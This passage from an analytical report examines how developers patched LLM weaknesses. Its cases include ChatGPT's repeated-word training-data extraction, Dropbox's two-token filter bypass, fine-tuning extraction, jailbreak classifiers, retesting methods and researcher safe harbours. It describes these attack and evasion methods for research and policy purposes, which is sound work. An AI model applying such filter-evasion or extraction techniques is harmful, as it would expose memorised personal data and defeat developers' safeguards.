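Then they asked the model to repeat a single word indefinitely. It would do so a few hundred times, then produce unrelated text, a behaviour they called divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was verbatim training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 unique passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*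 (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200.

These counts are probably too low because the comparison data was incomplete. The team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the nine-terabyte collection.

ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour revealed little about the weakness. In a further experiment, the team gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It produced the next 50 tokens correctly for only 3.5% of the passages, although it had produced all of them under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model without the chatbot training, completed 75% correctly. The chatbot training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

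The model thus had two weaknesses. It had memorised a great deal of text, and it could diverge from its chatbot behaviour and reveal that text. Asking it to repeat a word was only a way to exploit them. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* pointed out that OpenAI could easily filter out such requests, or train the model to refuse them, without fixing either weakness.

### A filter for single tokens

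OpenAI did install a filter. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, described what happened when the security team at the file-storage company Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, tested it. The dates they gave and those from the original researchers produce this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | A member of Nasr's team notices that ChatGPT behaves oddly when a word repeats |
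| 31 July 2023 | The team finds that some of the output matches a public training dataset |
| 30 August 2023 | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| 28 November 2023 | The team publishes, after a 90-day disclosure period |
| 4 January 2024 | Dropbox records OpenAI's API refusing a prompt full of one repeated token |
| 8–9 January 2024 | Dropbox obtains apparent training text by repeating sequences of two tokens |
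| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox reports this to OpenAI |
| 29 January 2024 | Dropbox finds that the API now refuses repeated multi-token sequences too |
| 19 March 2024 | Dropbox publishes, with OpenAI's agreement |

It is unclear exactly when OpenAI added the first filter. Breitenbach and Wood wrote in one place that OpenAI added it after the paper came out, and in another that filtering had begun by then. Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for working with them on mitigation, which links the filter to their report. This makes it a researcher-announced fix rather than a silent patch.

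Outsiders who tried the attack around the time of publication got different results, and one who tested only ChatGPT would have concluded that it no longer worked. ChatGPT refused when the reporter for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* tried it, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Some users who repeated the test also got a warning about OpenAI's terms. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, GPT-4 blocked the request, while GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's API repeated the word endlessly without an error or a leak. The same GPT-3.5 model on Microsoft's Azure cloud still diverged into random text, though the reporter could not confirm that any of it came from the training data.

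Dropbox changed the exploit only slightly. The filter detected one token repeated many times, so the team repeated a pair of tokens thousands of times instead. Nasr and colleagues had written that multi-token words never worked. The findings may be compatible, because Nasr and colleagues were describing requests for the model to repeat a word, whereas Dropbox put the repetitions in the prompt. When Dropbox asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase, the model did so for more than 10,700 tokens without diverging.

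The text that Dropbox recovered is weaker evidence of training data extraction than the text recovered in 2023. GPT-3.5 produced parts of four sentences from a software manual, and the longest matching stretch was 43 tokens, short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. GPT-4 sometimes produced a Bible passage that differed slightly from the published translation. Still, Dropbox could not get the same version of the passage by asking for it, and OpenAI confirmed that both results were training data extraction, according to Breitenbach and Wood.

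If OpenAI's confirmation was right, the first fix had blocked one form of input, and the models behind it could still diverge and reproduce training text. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless, because its filter fitted the best description of the attack then available, and a developer that bases a fix on a researcher's account also copies that account's mistakes. It is also unclear from these events whether OpenAI was working on the models themselves at the same time. The second fix took at most five days, and that speed is an advantage of filters. But because it was also a filter, it is equally poor evidence that the weakness was gone.

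### What the filters could not reach

The 2025 paper added an attack that did not involve repetition. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. Nasr and colleagues used 1,000 examples to turn the chatbot back into a model that continues whatever text it receives. When the examples were passages from the earlier attack, 16.9% of GPT-3.5's output was copied from elsewhere in the comparison data, nearly six times the rate under the repeated-word attack. The fine-tuning cost about $3. The method also worked on GPT-4, which the team could use through special access from OpenAI, and more weakly on the open-weight Llama 2 Chat.

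A filter for repeated words cannot affect the fine-tuning attack. The 2025 paper described the original attack as patched, but said that divergence in general remained and that the fine-tuning attack would be hard to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning API. Removing fine-tuning would close this route for good, but removing a feature usually hurts legitimate users too. Customers pay for fine-tuning to adapt models to their own work, and almost none of them want to extract anyone's data.

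Later tests of the two weaknesses had mixed results. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) bypassed input filters to retry the repetition attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only kept repeating. GPT-5-mini did not refuse, so a filter probably wasn't what prevented the divergence, and OpenAI may have made at least this model less prone to it. The test did not try to extract training data, and the result from one small model is weak evidence about OpenAI's other models.

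Memorisation persisted despite the filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 in which researchers got commercial systems to reproduce text from copyrighted books, even with safeguards in place. GPT-4.1 was among the harder targets, needing many more attempts than others and eventually refusing to continue after researchers had recovered about 4% of a book. Both original weaknesses therefore still existed among leading commercial models two years after the first report, though not necessarily in the same model.

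### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that a developer need not always be one variant behind. It tested whether a developer that has seen one successful jailbreak of each kind can block the rest of that kind. It used six existing jailbreak methods, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading up to it over several turns. These methods need no access to weights, so the results concern classifiers in general rather than transfer attacks in particular.

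Their best defence worked in four steps:

1. The developer observes one successful example of each method.
2. A second language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, which apply the same trick to other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains an input classifier on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses no more of the harmless training prompts than before.

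The researchers then attacked three models protected by the classifier, the closed GPT-4o and two open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. They made new attempts with the same six methods and with altered versions that the classifier had never seen, such as one using a different cipher. The attack success rate fell on average by 99.6% for the original methods and by 93.6% for the altered versions. These reductions are relative to the earlier rate, so about one in 16 of the altered attacks that would have worked before still did.

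Peng and colleagues also tested a set of pattern filters, which a language model wrote from the same imitations. The filters cut the success of the familiar methods more than fifteenfold but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the classifier did. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between the first two rows of the table of fixes, and the classifier clearly performed better. Much of its advantage came from the imitations. Attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both groups without them, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

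The classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers noted that this probably made the result look better. Customers with unusual requests might see more refusals.

A classifier like this might well have caught Dropbox's variant, since a language model asked to imitate a repeated-token attack could easily have repeated two tokens instead of one, but nobody tested this. The repeated-word case is therefore good evidence against narrow filters but not against deliberately broad fixes.

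It is less certain how far the result extends to real attackers. The "unseen" attacks were variations the researchers had prepared in advance, using methods the classifier had been trained on. Real attackers can probe a classifier and adjust. One of the six methods failed completely against the ordinary classifier until the researchers added a sentence aimed at the classifier itself. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew about the defence might design attacks around it. They also warned that the approach depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack, which may be too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

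A more recent paper, *AttentionSwitch* (2026), went beyond testing variants of known methods. It describes a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the components of a model that control how tokens influence one another. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version trained on three families of attack and 97.2% for one trained only on GCG suffixes. A defence can apparently learn to respond to an attacker's goal as well as the form of the prompt, which makes the exploit's wording less important.

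The drawback of this breadth was that all versions wrongly refused 10–11% of the prompts in a test for excessive caution, though they let through at least 97% of ordinary harmless prompts. Even when 97% of attacks are rejected, three in a hundred still get through, and an attacker may be able to send thousands.

### Does removal require retraining from scratch?

Developers can retrain a model by fine-tuning its existing weights, which is how they usually teach a model to refuse, or by discarding the weights and training from scratch, which costs far more. Some people argue that only training from scratch guarantees that a weakness is removed.

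In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) made the claim more carefully, writing that safety fine-tuning and unlearning (which tries to delete particular knowledge from a trained model) are not robust, and that a robust patch would "likely" require retraining. The ChatGPT results support the first part. The chat and instruct versions of GPT-3.5 had memorised the same passages, though their fine-tuning probably differed. And if $3 of fine-tuning can make the model reproduce memorised text again, OpenAI's own fine-tuning can't have deleted it.

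Developers have stopped some attacks, perhaps by fine-tuning. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist optimised suffixes better than earlier ones did, which fits the low transfer rates that Hofer and colleagues found. It also notes that attacks spread over several turns remain effective, citing a method from a 2024 paper with a success rate above 70%, though that figure may be out of date. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if training teaches a model to recognise particular kinds of attack but leaves it able to answer the underlying request.

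Retraining from scratch does not guarantee removal either. It will remove a memorised passage if the developer takes every copy out of the training data, but finding every copy is difficult. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the open model Pythia, one of them trained on data with duplicates removed. In that version, the estimated number of extractable sequences fell only from 4.4 million to 4.1 million, and the share of output copied from the training data rose from 0.45% to 0.58%.

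Most jailbreaks exploit general abilities, such as following instructions and playing a role, that the developer wants to keep, so there is no passage to remove. A new model built the same way will probably have the same weakness. The 2025 paper found divergence in all 12 open models it tested, although several organisations had trained them.

Zingg and colleagues were also writing mainly about models with public weights, where anyone can remove a filter or undo the safety training. The developer of a closed model can filter every request and can withdraw a feature from everyone at once. If an attack depends on that feature, withdrawing it stops the attack as surely as a new model would and costs far less. Retraining a closed model from scratch is therefore not always necessary, and it is not always sufficient. The case for retraining is strongest in the narrow situation where a developer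 must be certain that particular text is no longer in the weights.

### Testing a fix

Someone who wants to know whether a weakness has gone should begin with the original input, on the same product and with the same settings, and should send it many times. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. A single retest could easily miss a result like Dropbox's Bible passage, which appeared on some attempts and not on others. It also helps to send harmless inputs that look like the attack. If the system refuses those too, it is probably matching a pattern.

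If the original input fails, the tester tries close variants, changing one feature at a time, such as the length of the repeated unit or the form of the request. The tester also tries the other places where the developer offers the same model. In late 2023 the original request failed on ChatGPT, but a test of Microsoft's cloud already gave reason to doubt that the weakness had been removed, and a two-token variant got past the filter within weeks.

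The last step is to try new attacks of the same class, which target the same weakness by a different method. For memorised text, the fine-tuning attack was one example. For a transfer attack, this step takes fairly little effort because the tester can run the search on a surrogate again. The companies' blocks failed such a test in 2023, when Kolter produced new strings that got past them.

A system that withstands all of these attacks may still have the weakness if a good filter is blocking them. The developer can check by running the attacks with its filters switched off and by testing the model as it was before safety training. Outsiders can do this only if the developer also sells a less processed version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

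## Terms of service, warnings and account bans

A thorough retest means sending an attack to a closed product dozens of times and then trying variants. Doing this without permission usually breaks the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that AI companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate flaws. That phrase could cover anything from an unenforced clause to a closed account, which have very different practical effects.

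| Measure | What the developer does | Effect on someone repeating a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the terms | Prohibits a kind of use in advance | The test still runs, but the tester or the tester's university may decide against it |
| Automated warning | Sends a notice when software flags a request | The tester keeps access but may stop early |
| Account suspension | Cuts off access, temporarily or for good | The test ends, along with any other work on the account |
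| Legal threat | Warns of a lawsuit or files one | The tester may keep access but hesitate to continue or publish |

Even a warning can make a retest misleading if it leads the tester to stop early. An attack that works 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing three times in a row, so a tester who stops after three attempts may wrongly conclude that the developer has fixed the problem.

### What the terms prohibit

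Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". They also may not extract output automatically, or reverse engineer the models except where the law overrides that restriction. A script that sends hundreds of jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT, as a transfer test might require, would break at least two of these rules. OpenAI's separate *Services Agreement* for businesses and API users also prohibits bypassing safety mitigations.

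OpenAI's Terms of Use contain no exemption for research. OpenAI also reserves the right to enforce a rule it has previously ignored, so researchers can't assume they have permission to do something because their colleagues did it without being penalized.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing guardrails through jailbreaking or prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its exemption for security research is part of the rules on breaking into computer systems, and covers systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Someone who jailbreaks Claude is testing Anthropic's system, so they still need Anthropic's permission.

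Google's rules are harder to identify. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025 and found no clearly designated policy for Gemini. Google had a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, separate terms for the Gemini API, and general terms for all its APIs. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that independent research into how easily guardrails fail would be prohibited "despite its importance".

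### The repeated-word warning of December 2023

Days after Nasr and colleagues published their repeated-word attack, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT was flagging such requests. It wrote in the subheading that OpenAI had banned the technique. The case is only a comparison because the attack did not come from an open-weight model.

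Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reports trying similar prompts and getting a more cautious warning that the behaviour "may violate our content policy or terms of service". The terms at the time prohibited "any automated or programmatic method to extract data", except as permitted through the API, but did not mention asking the chatbot to repeat words. OpenAI declined to comment on whether such requests now broke its policies.

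The clause covered automated extraction, so it was a poor fit for people who saw the message after typing one request into a chat window. OpenAI could have argued that anyone who asks for endless repetition to obtain training data is extracting data, but they were not doing so by automated means. Nasr and colleagues, who spent $200 on queries, came much closer to automated extraction, although the exception for the API may have covered them.

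A technical filter with a standard notice explains more of the evidence. The notice was worded generally enough to accompany any flagged request. OpenAI's API filter matched patterns rather than judging users' intentions, and Dropbox got past it a month later by repeating two tokens instead of one. OpenAI may have used separate filters for the API and ChatGPT, so this comparison is only suggestive.

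The notice could still have been a first step towards enforcement. OpenAI's help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* now describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", but adds that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. It lists attempts to get around safety filters among the reasons for a warning. If OpenAI counted the messages of December 2023 against users' accounts, the filter was also part of its enforcement. Anthropic's current policy avoids this ambiguity by stating that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and a similar statement from OpenAI would have answered the reporters' question.

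The most likely explanation is therefore that a filter displayed a stock notice, and the coverage made it sound like a new rule. Readers who believed the reports of a ban might also have assumed that OpenAI had dealt with the attack, but a small variant still worked in January.

### Warnings about o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's warnings in 2024 looked much more like enforcement. Its o1 models worked through problems step by step before answering, but OpenAI kept the full reasoning hidden and warned some users who tried to get the models to reveal it. These users were questioning o1 directly, so this was not an open-model attack.

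According to PC Gamer, some of these users received an email that began "Please halt this activity". It warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", evidently meaning the o1 models, if they committed further violations. Landymore described the same threat in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. Both articles drew on reporting by Ars Technica, so they do not confirm it independently.

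The email told a particular account holder to stop and named a penalty. The penalty covered only some models, but it would have ended the work of anyone studying them.

One user claimed that the words "reasoning trace" were enough to trigger the warning. If so, the software was simply matching phrases, and it could have warned people who weren't trying to get around any restrictions.

The usual safety argument for such rules is also weaker here, because the hidden reasoning mainly reveals how the product works, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to produce something harmful. A developer might have safety reasons to hide the reasoning, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in keeping it from competitors.

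### Suspensions and legal threats

Good evidence of bans is scarce. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers did or what reasons the companies gave.

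The paper's one detailed example concerns the artist Reid Southen, one of its co-authors. He tested the image generator Midjourney directly, with no open-weight surrogate, and found what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Replacing accounts can quickly cost hundreds of dollars because there are no refunds, and the company may also block the user's credit card and email address. Anthropic's policy prohibits using a different account to get around a ban.

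These cases don't show how common suspensions are. Longpre et al. drew on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and acknowledged that this left out people who had decided not to do such research. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Many researchers apparently wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, then copy that person's methods.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) deals mainly with the lack of good ways to report jailbreaks and mentions only briefly that researchers may not feel safe reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of extremely harmful answers. The article does not specify whether he had developed it on an open-weight model. He was in effect telling the company that he had broken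 its rules, but he received only an automated reply. His problem was being ignored, although one case is little evidence of how the company treats others.

Fear of suspension also affects which models people study. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could attack them on their own computers without risking an account. Researchers can mostly develop a transfer attack on such models, but to learn whether it affects commercial products, they still have to test it on a closed model, under that model's terms.

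Lawsuits are less likely than account bans, but they could do a researcher far more harm than losing an account. Longpre and colleagues identified two American laws that developers might use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. It is unclear how well either law fits an attack made only of text. The closest example Longpre and colleagues give from generative AI is an allegation OpenAI made in its own defence, not a suit against a researcher. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

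Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it would not stop a company from suing.

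### The case for a safe harbour

Developers have good reason to write broad rules, because a researcher and a criminal can send the same prompt, and the answer is equally dangerous whoever asked for it. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, malicious users would make that claim too. Anthropic faces a similar problem with requests to help test computer security. It says the difference between legitimate and harmful work depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company expects its Fable 5 model to block the riskier requests until it has better ways to give only trusted users access.

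Longpre and colleagues argued that a company can tell researchers from criminals without relying on how people describe themselves. They proposed two voluntary commitments that together would form a safe harbour for people testing systems in good faith.

The first protection is a legal one, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, treats their work as authorised under computer-crime law, and waives the terms that would otherwise prohibit it. In return, researchers test only permitted systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer should not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had at the time. The protection depends on conduct, so a criminal would gain nothing just by claiming to be a researcher.

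The second is technical, meaning that the developer does not suspend the accounts of researchers who follow these rules. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the developer could review suspensions afterwards against published criteria, allow appeals and commit to restoring wrongly suspended accounts. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared. OpenAI was one of the three, and its current terms still offer an appeal.

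Reviewing conduct afterwards is easier to justify for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a court examines what someone has already done, while a suspension may be meant to stop harm still under way. But a safe harbour would let a developer keep its classifiers running. An impostor who passed the vetting would keep an account for longer but would still have to get past the same safeguards as everyone else. The developer could also suspend an account that looked dangerous and review the decision quickly.

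Even a quick review of an account ban might take too long for someone repeating a published test. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variant within five days of the report, so an account restored after two weeks could give access to a system that had already changed. Vetting researchers in advance avoids this delay, but it favours people with the right connections. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. Independent researchers would then have to rely on appeals.

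A company that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution, and producing some kinds of content is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, protections of their own.

### Which protections cover jailbreaks

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real change, because existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised account access. But Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. OpenAI says it values "hackers acting in good faith", which does not make clear whether jailbreaks are among the flaws it means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that safe harbours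 may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels.

Anthropic is more welcoming. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to email reports of jailbreaks with enough detail for the company to replicate them. But someone who had found a jailbreak without prior authorisation would be reporting their own breach of the Usage Policy. Anthropic may well treat the invitation as permission, but the researcher has to trust that it will. Those accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* face less uncertainty because the programme exists to find jailbreaks of the company's classifiers, although participants take on confidentiality duties.

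Anthropic also runs a programme that covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Being able to tell other companies is especially useful for transfer attacks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Google said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers reports through the product itself. Results from Peng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that fixes must take so long, since their classifier blocked most variants of a known attack after seeing one example. Even if a fix took years, a company could still promise not to ban the people who report the problem.

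In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that do so agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if someone else sues them. The announcement included no commitment to keep accounts open and no names of adopters. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. HackerOne's record for an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, lists the ordinary security safe harbour but has an empty AI field. It does not show whether Anthropic's current programme has adopted the new safe harbour.

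The HackerOne framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who wants to try one transfer attack on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would need protection from all three developers.

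## Disputing that an attack represents the real system or the real risk

A developer can also leave a researcher's account open and accept that the attack worked in the test, but deny that the test reflects its real system, normal use or actual risk. This denial is called a representativeness objection. Developers are sometimes right to raise one, and each kind rests on a factual claim that somebody could check.

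| Objection | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate differs from our model | The attack works on the surrogate but keeps failing on the closed system | The attack works on the closed system itself | Anyone with an account, while the tested system is still available |
| The test used an old version or lacked product safeguards | The attack fails on the current product with its safeguards running | The attack still works there | The tester has a record of the test, but only the developer knows which safeguards were running |
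| The output was invented or harmless | The output differs from the real text or data, or an expert finds it useless | The output matches an independent record, or an expert finds that it works | The tester has the output, and often only the developer has the original |
| The attack is narrow or gives nothing unavailable elsewhere | Weaker public models do the same without a jailbreak | The attack works on many tasks, or achieves things that other available models cannot | Anyone who has the full report can test public models, but only the developer can test its own model without safeguards |

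### The surrogate is a different model

If researchers attack only open models and then warn about ChatGPT, OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT is a different model. Some of the best support for this reply comes from an academic paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), which tested how reliably suffixes found with GCG, the search method from the 2023 study, transfer between models.

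They repeated the search on three sets of surrogates that Zou and colleagues had used: the smaller Vicuna model, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco together. For each set they produced three suffixes, allowing up to 24 hours of computing for each. They then added the suffixes to 25 harmful requests, sent these to 13 open models, and used Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, to judge the answers. Their measure was the change in the attack success rate (ASR), with negative values counted as zero:

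$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

The subtraction matters because some models answer a few harmful requests without any attack. The test also favoured the attacker because it used the same 25 requests as the search.

Even so, the mean change was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The most resistant models had all learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimisation. Models that had learned only to imitate example answers were generally easier to break, even if they refused plain harmful requests.

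Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between closely related models. Those found on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. When Meade and colleagues ran the search directly on the 13B model, the suffixes raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points on average.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a suffix will work on an untested model. They don't prove that no widely transferable suffix exists, and Meade and colleagues didn't claim that they do. The study covered one search method with a one-day limit. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable", where the earlier version said "not universal".

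Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They avoided firm conclusions about either model because they didn't know which filters or system prompts were in use, or whether OpenAI had patched the models against such suffixes. A silent patch can therefore make a transfer attack look weaker than it was, and the developer can cite the weak result.

Newer studies partly support these doubts. Hofer and colleagues saw very little transfer to most of the closed models they tested, but *JailBound* reported much more. Both studies measured transfer on the closed models themselves, so the surrogate objection doesn't apply to either result.

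### What a direct test settles

Testing an attack directly on GPT-4 answers the objection that it was developed on a surrogate model such as Vicuna. Researchers use the surrogate only to find the input. If they send that input to GPT-4 and it complies, its response is evidence that the attack works on GPT-4, however much the two models differ.

A direct test shows only how the tested system behaved on the date of the test. Zou and colleagues had direct results for five closed models in July 2023, but these are not evidence about later models or about companies whose systems the team did not test. A direct test also needs a comparison without the attack, because a model may comply anyway, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the 2023 study.

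Developers can also overstate what a failed transfer means. If adversarial suffixes found using a small open model do not work on a closed one, that is evidence only that this method of attack fails. Prompts found in another way may still break the model.

Researchers often make claims about models they have not tested. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for problems including the surrogate fallacy, which means applying findings from particular models to other models, or to whole classes of models, without enough testing. They found it in 34 papers (47.2%). It ran throughout 14, affected part of another 19, and was likely present in one. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem.

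The 47.2% figure doesn't measure how often transfer attacks fail on closed models. Nearly half of the 72 papers used language models as tools, for example to find bugs in software, instead of studying the security of the models themselves. A claim that goes beyond its evidence can also be true. But a developer has a good case when it raises the surrogate objection against a paper with no direct test, and the researchers can often answer the objection by running that test.

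### Old versions and missing safeguards

A developer may reply that it has since replaced the version a researcher tested. Evertz and colleagues showed that the version does matter. They put a secret key in the system prompts of several OpenAI models, told the models to keep it confidential, and then tried to extract it. They made 1,000 attempts on each dated version, spread over 16 kinds of attack.

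| Model | Oldest version tested | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023) | 16.11% (January 2024) |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023) | 8.05% (June 2023) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023) | 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024) | 0.20% (November 2024) |

The attacks worked more than three times as often on the newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the older one, a difference far too large to be chance. Chance could explain the changes in GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o seems to have improved, but only from about ten successful attacks in 1,000 to two. A developer can therefore say that an old result might not hold for its current model, but it can't assume that the current model is safer without running the attack again.

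In the same test, the open model CodeLlama revealed the key in about 18% of attempts at full precision, but in about 70% when compressed to two bits per weight. A researcher who develops an attack on a compressed copy may therefore misjudge how vulnerable even the full-precision open model is.

The objection about missing safeguards can also be fair. In 2023, testing Claude only through the API would have exaggerated the risk to people using the chat interface, which seemed to have an extra content filter. But the API is also a real system that businesses build products on, so the result is valid there. Researchers should not present it as applying to the chat product.

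Checking a developer's claim that an attack doesn't represent the real system takes evidence from both the researcher and the developer. The researcher should have the test date, the version name, the settings and the model's full answers, though many papers leave out the version. The developer knows which filters and system prompt were running on that date, and may still be able to recreate that setup. Everyone else can test only the system the developer offers now.

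Silent patching makes it easy to misuse the objection that an attack was tested on an old version. Suppose a company receives a report in May, blocks the attack in June without announcing it, and tells a journalist in July that the attack doesn't work on its current system. The statement is true, but readers will probably conclude that the researcher was wrong. The company could prevent this by also stating whether the attack worked on the version the researcher tested.

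### Invented or harmless output

Language models make things up, so a model that appears to reveal a secret may have invented it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave this explanation in 2025 to the CERT Coordination Center, a US government-sponsored body that passes reports of security flaws to the companies affected.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. One used a fictional scenario, and the other asked the model how it should not reply. The advisory does not mention an open-weight surrogate, so the case is only a comparison for attacks developed on one.

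In a reply dated 27 March 2025, DeepSeek addressed an example in which its model had supposedly revealed "internal parameters" and its system prompt. After an internal discussion, the company had concluded that the model hallucinated, or invented, both and that no real information had leaked. It called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

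DeepSeek denied the leak but acknowledged the jailbreak. The advisory still lists DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although its description names DeepSeek among the affected services. Anyone who read only the status would think the attack had failed against DeepSeek.

The explanation is plausible, because a model can easily invent a convincing system prompt. But DeepSeek's statement included nothing that an outsider could check. DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, which would help test a claim about their architecture, but a hosted chatbot's system prompt is not in the weights. The company could have settled that part of the question by publishing the real prompt. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so anyone can compare a supposed leak from Claude with the original.

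A tester who doesn't have the original prompt can ask the model for it in many new conversations. Invented text tends to vary, so getting the same wording each time suggests that the text is real. It doesn't prove it, since a model can repeat the same invention. A match with an independent record is much stronger evidence. Nasr and colleagues, for example, compared ChatGPT's output with text from the web.

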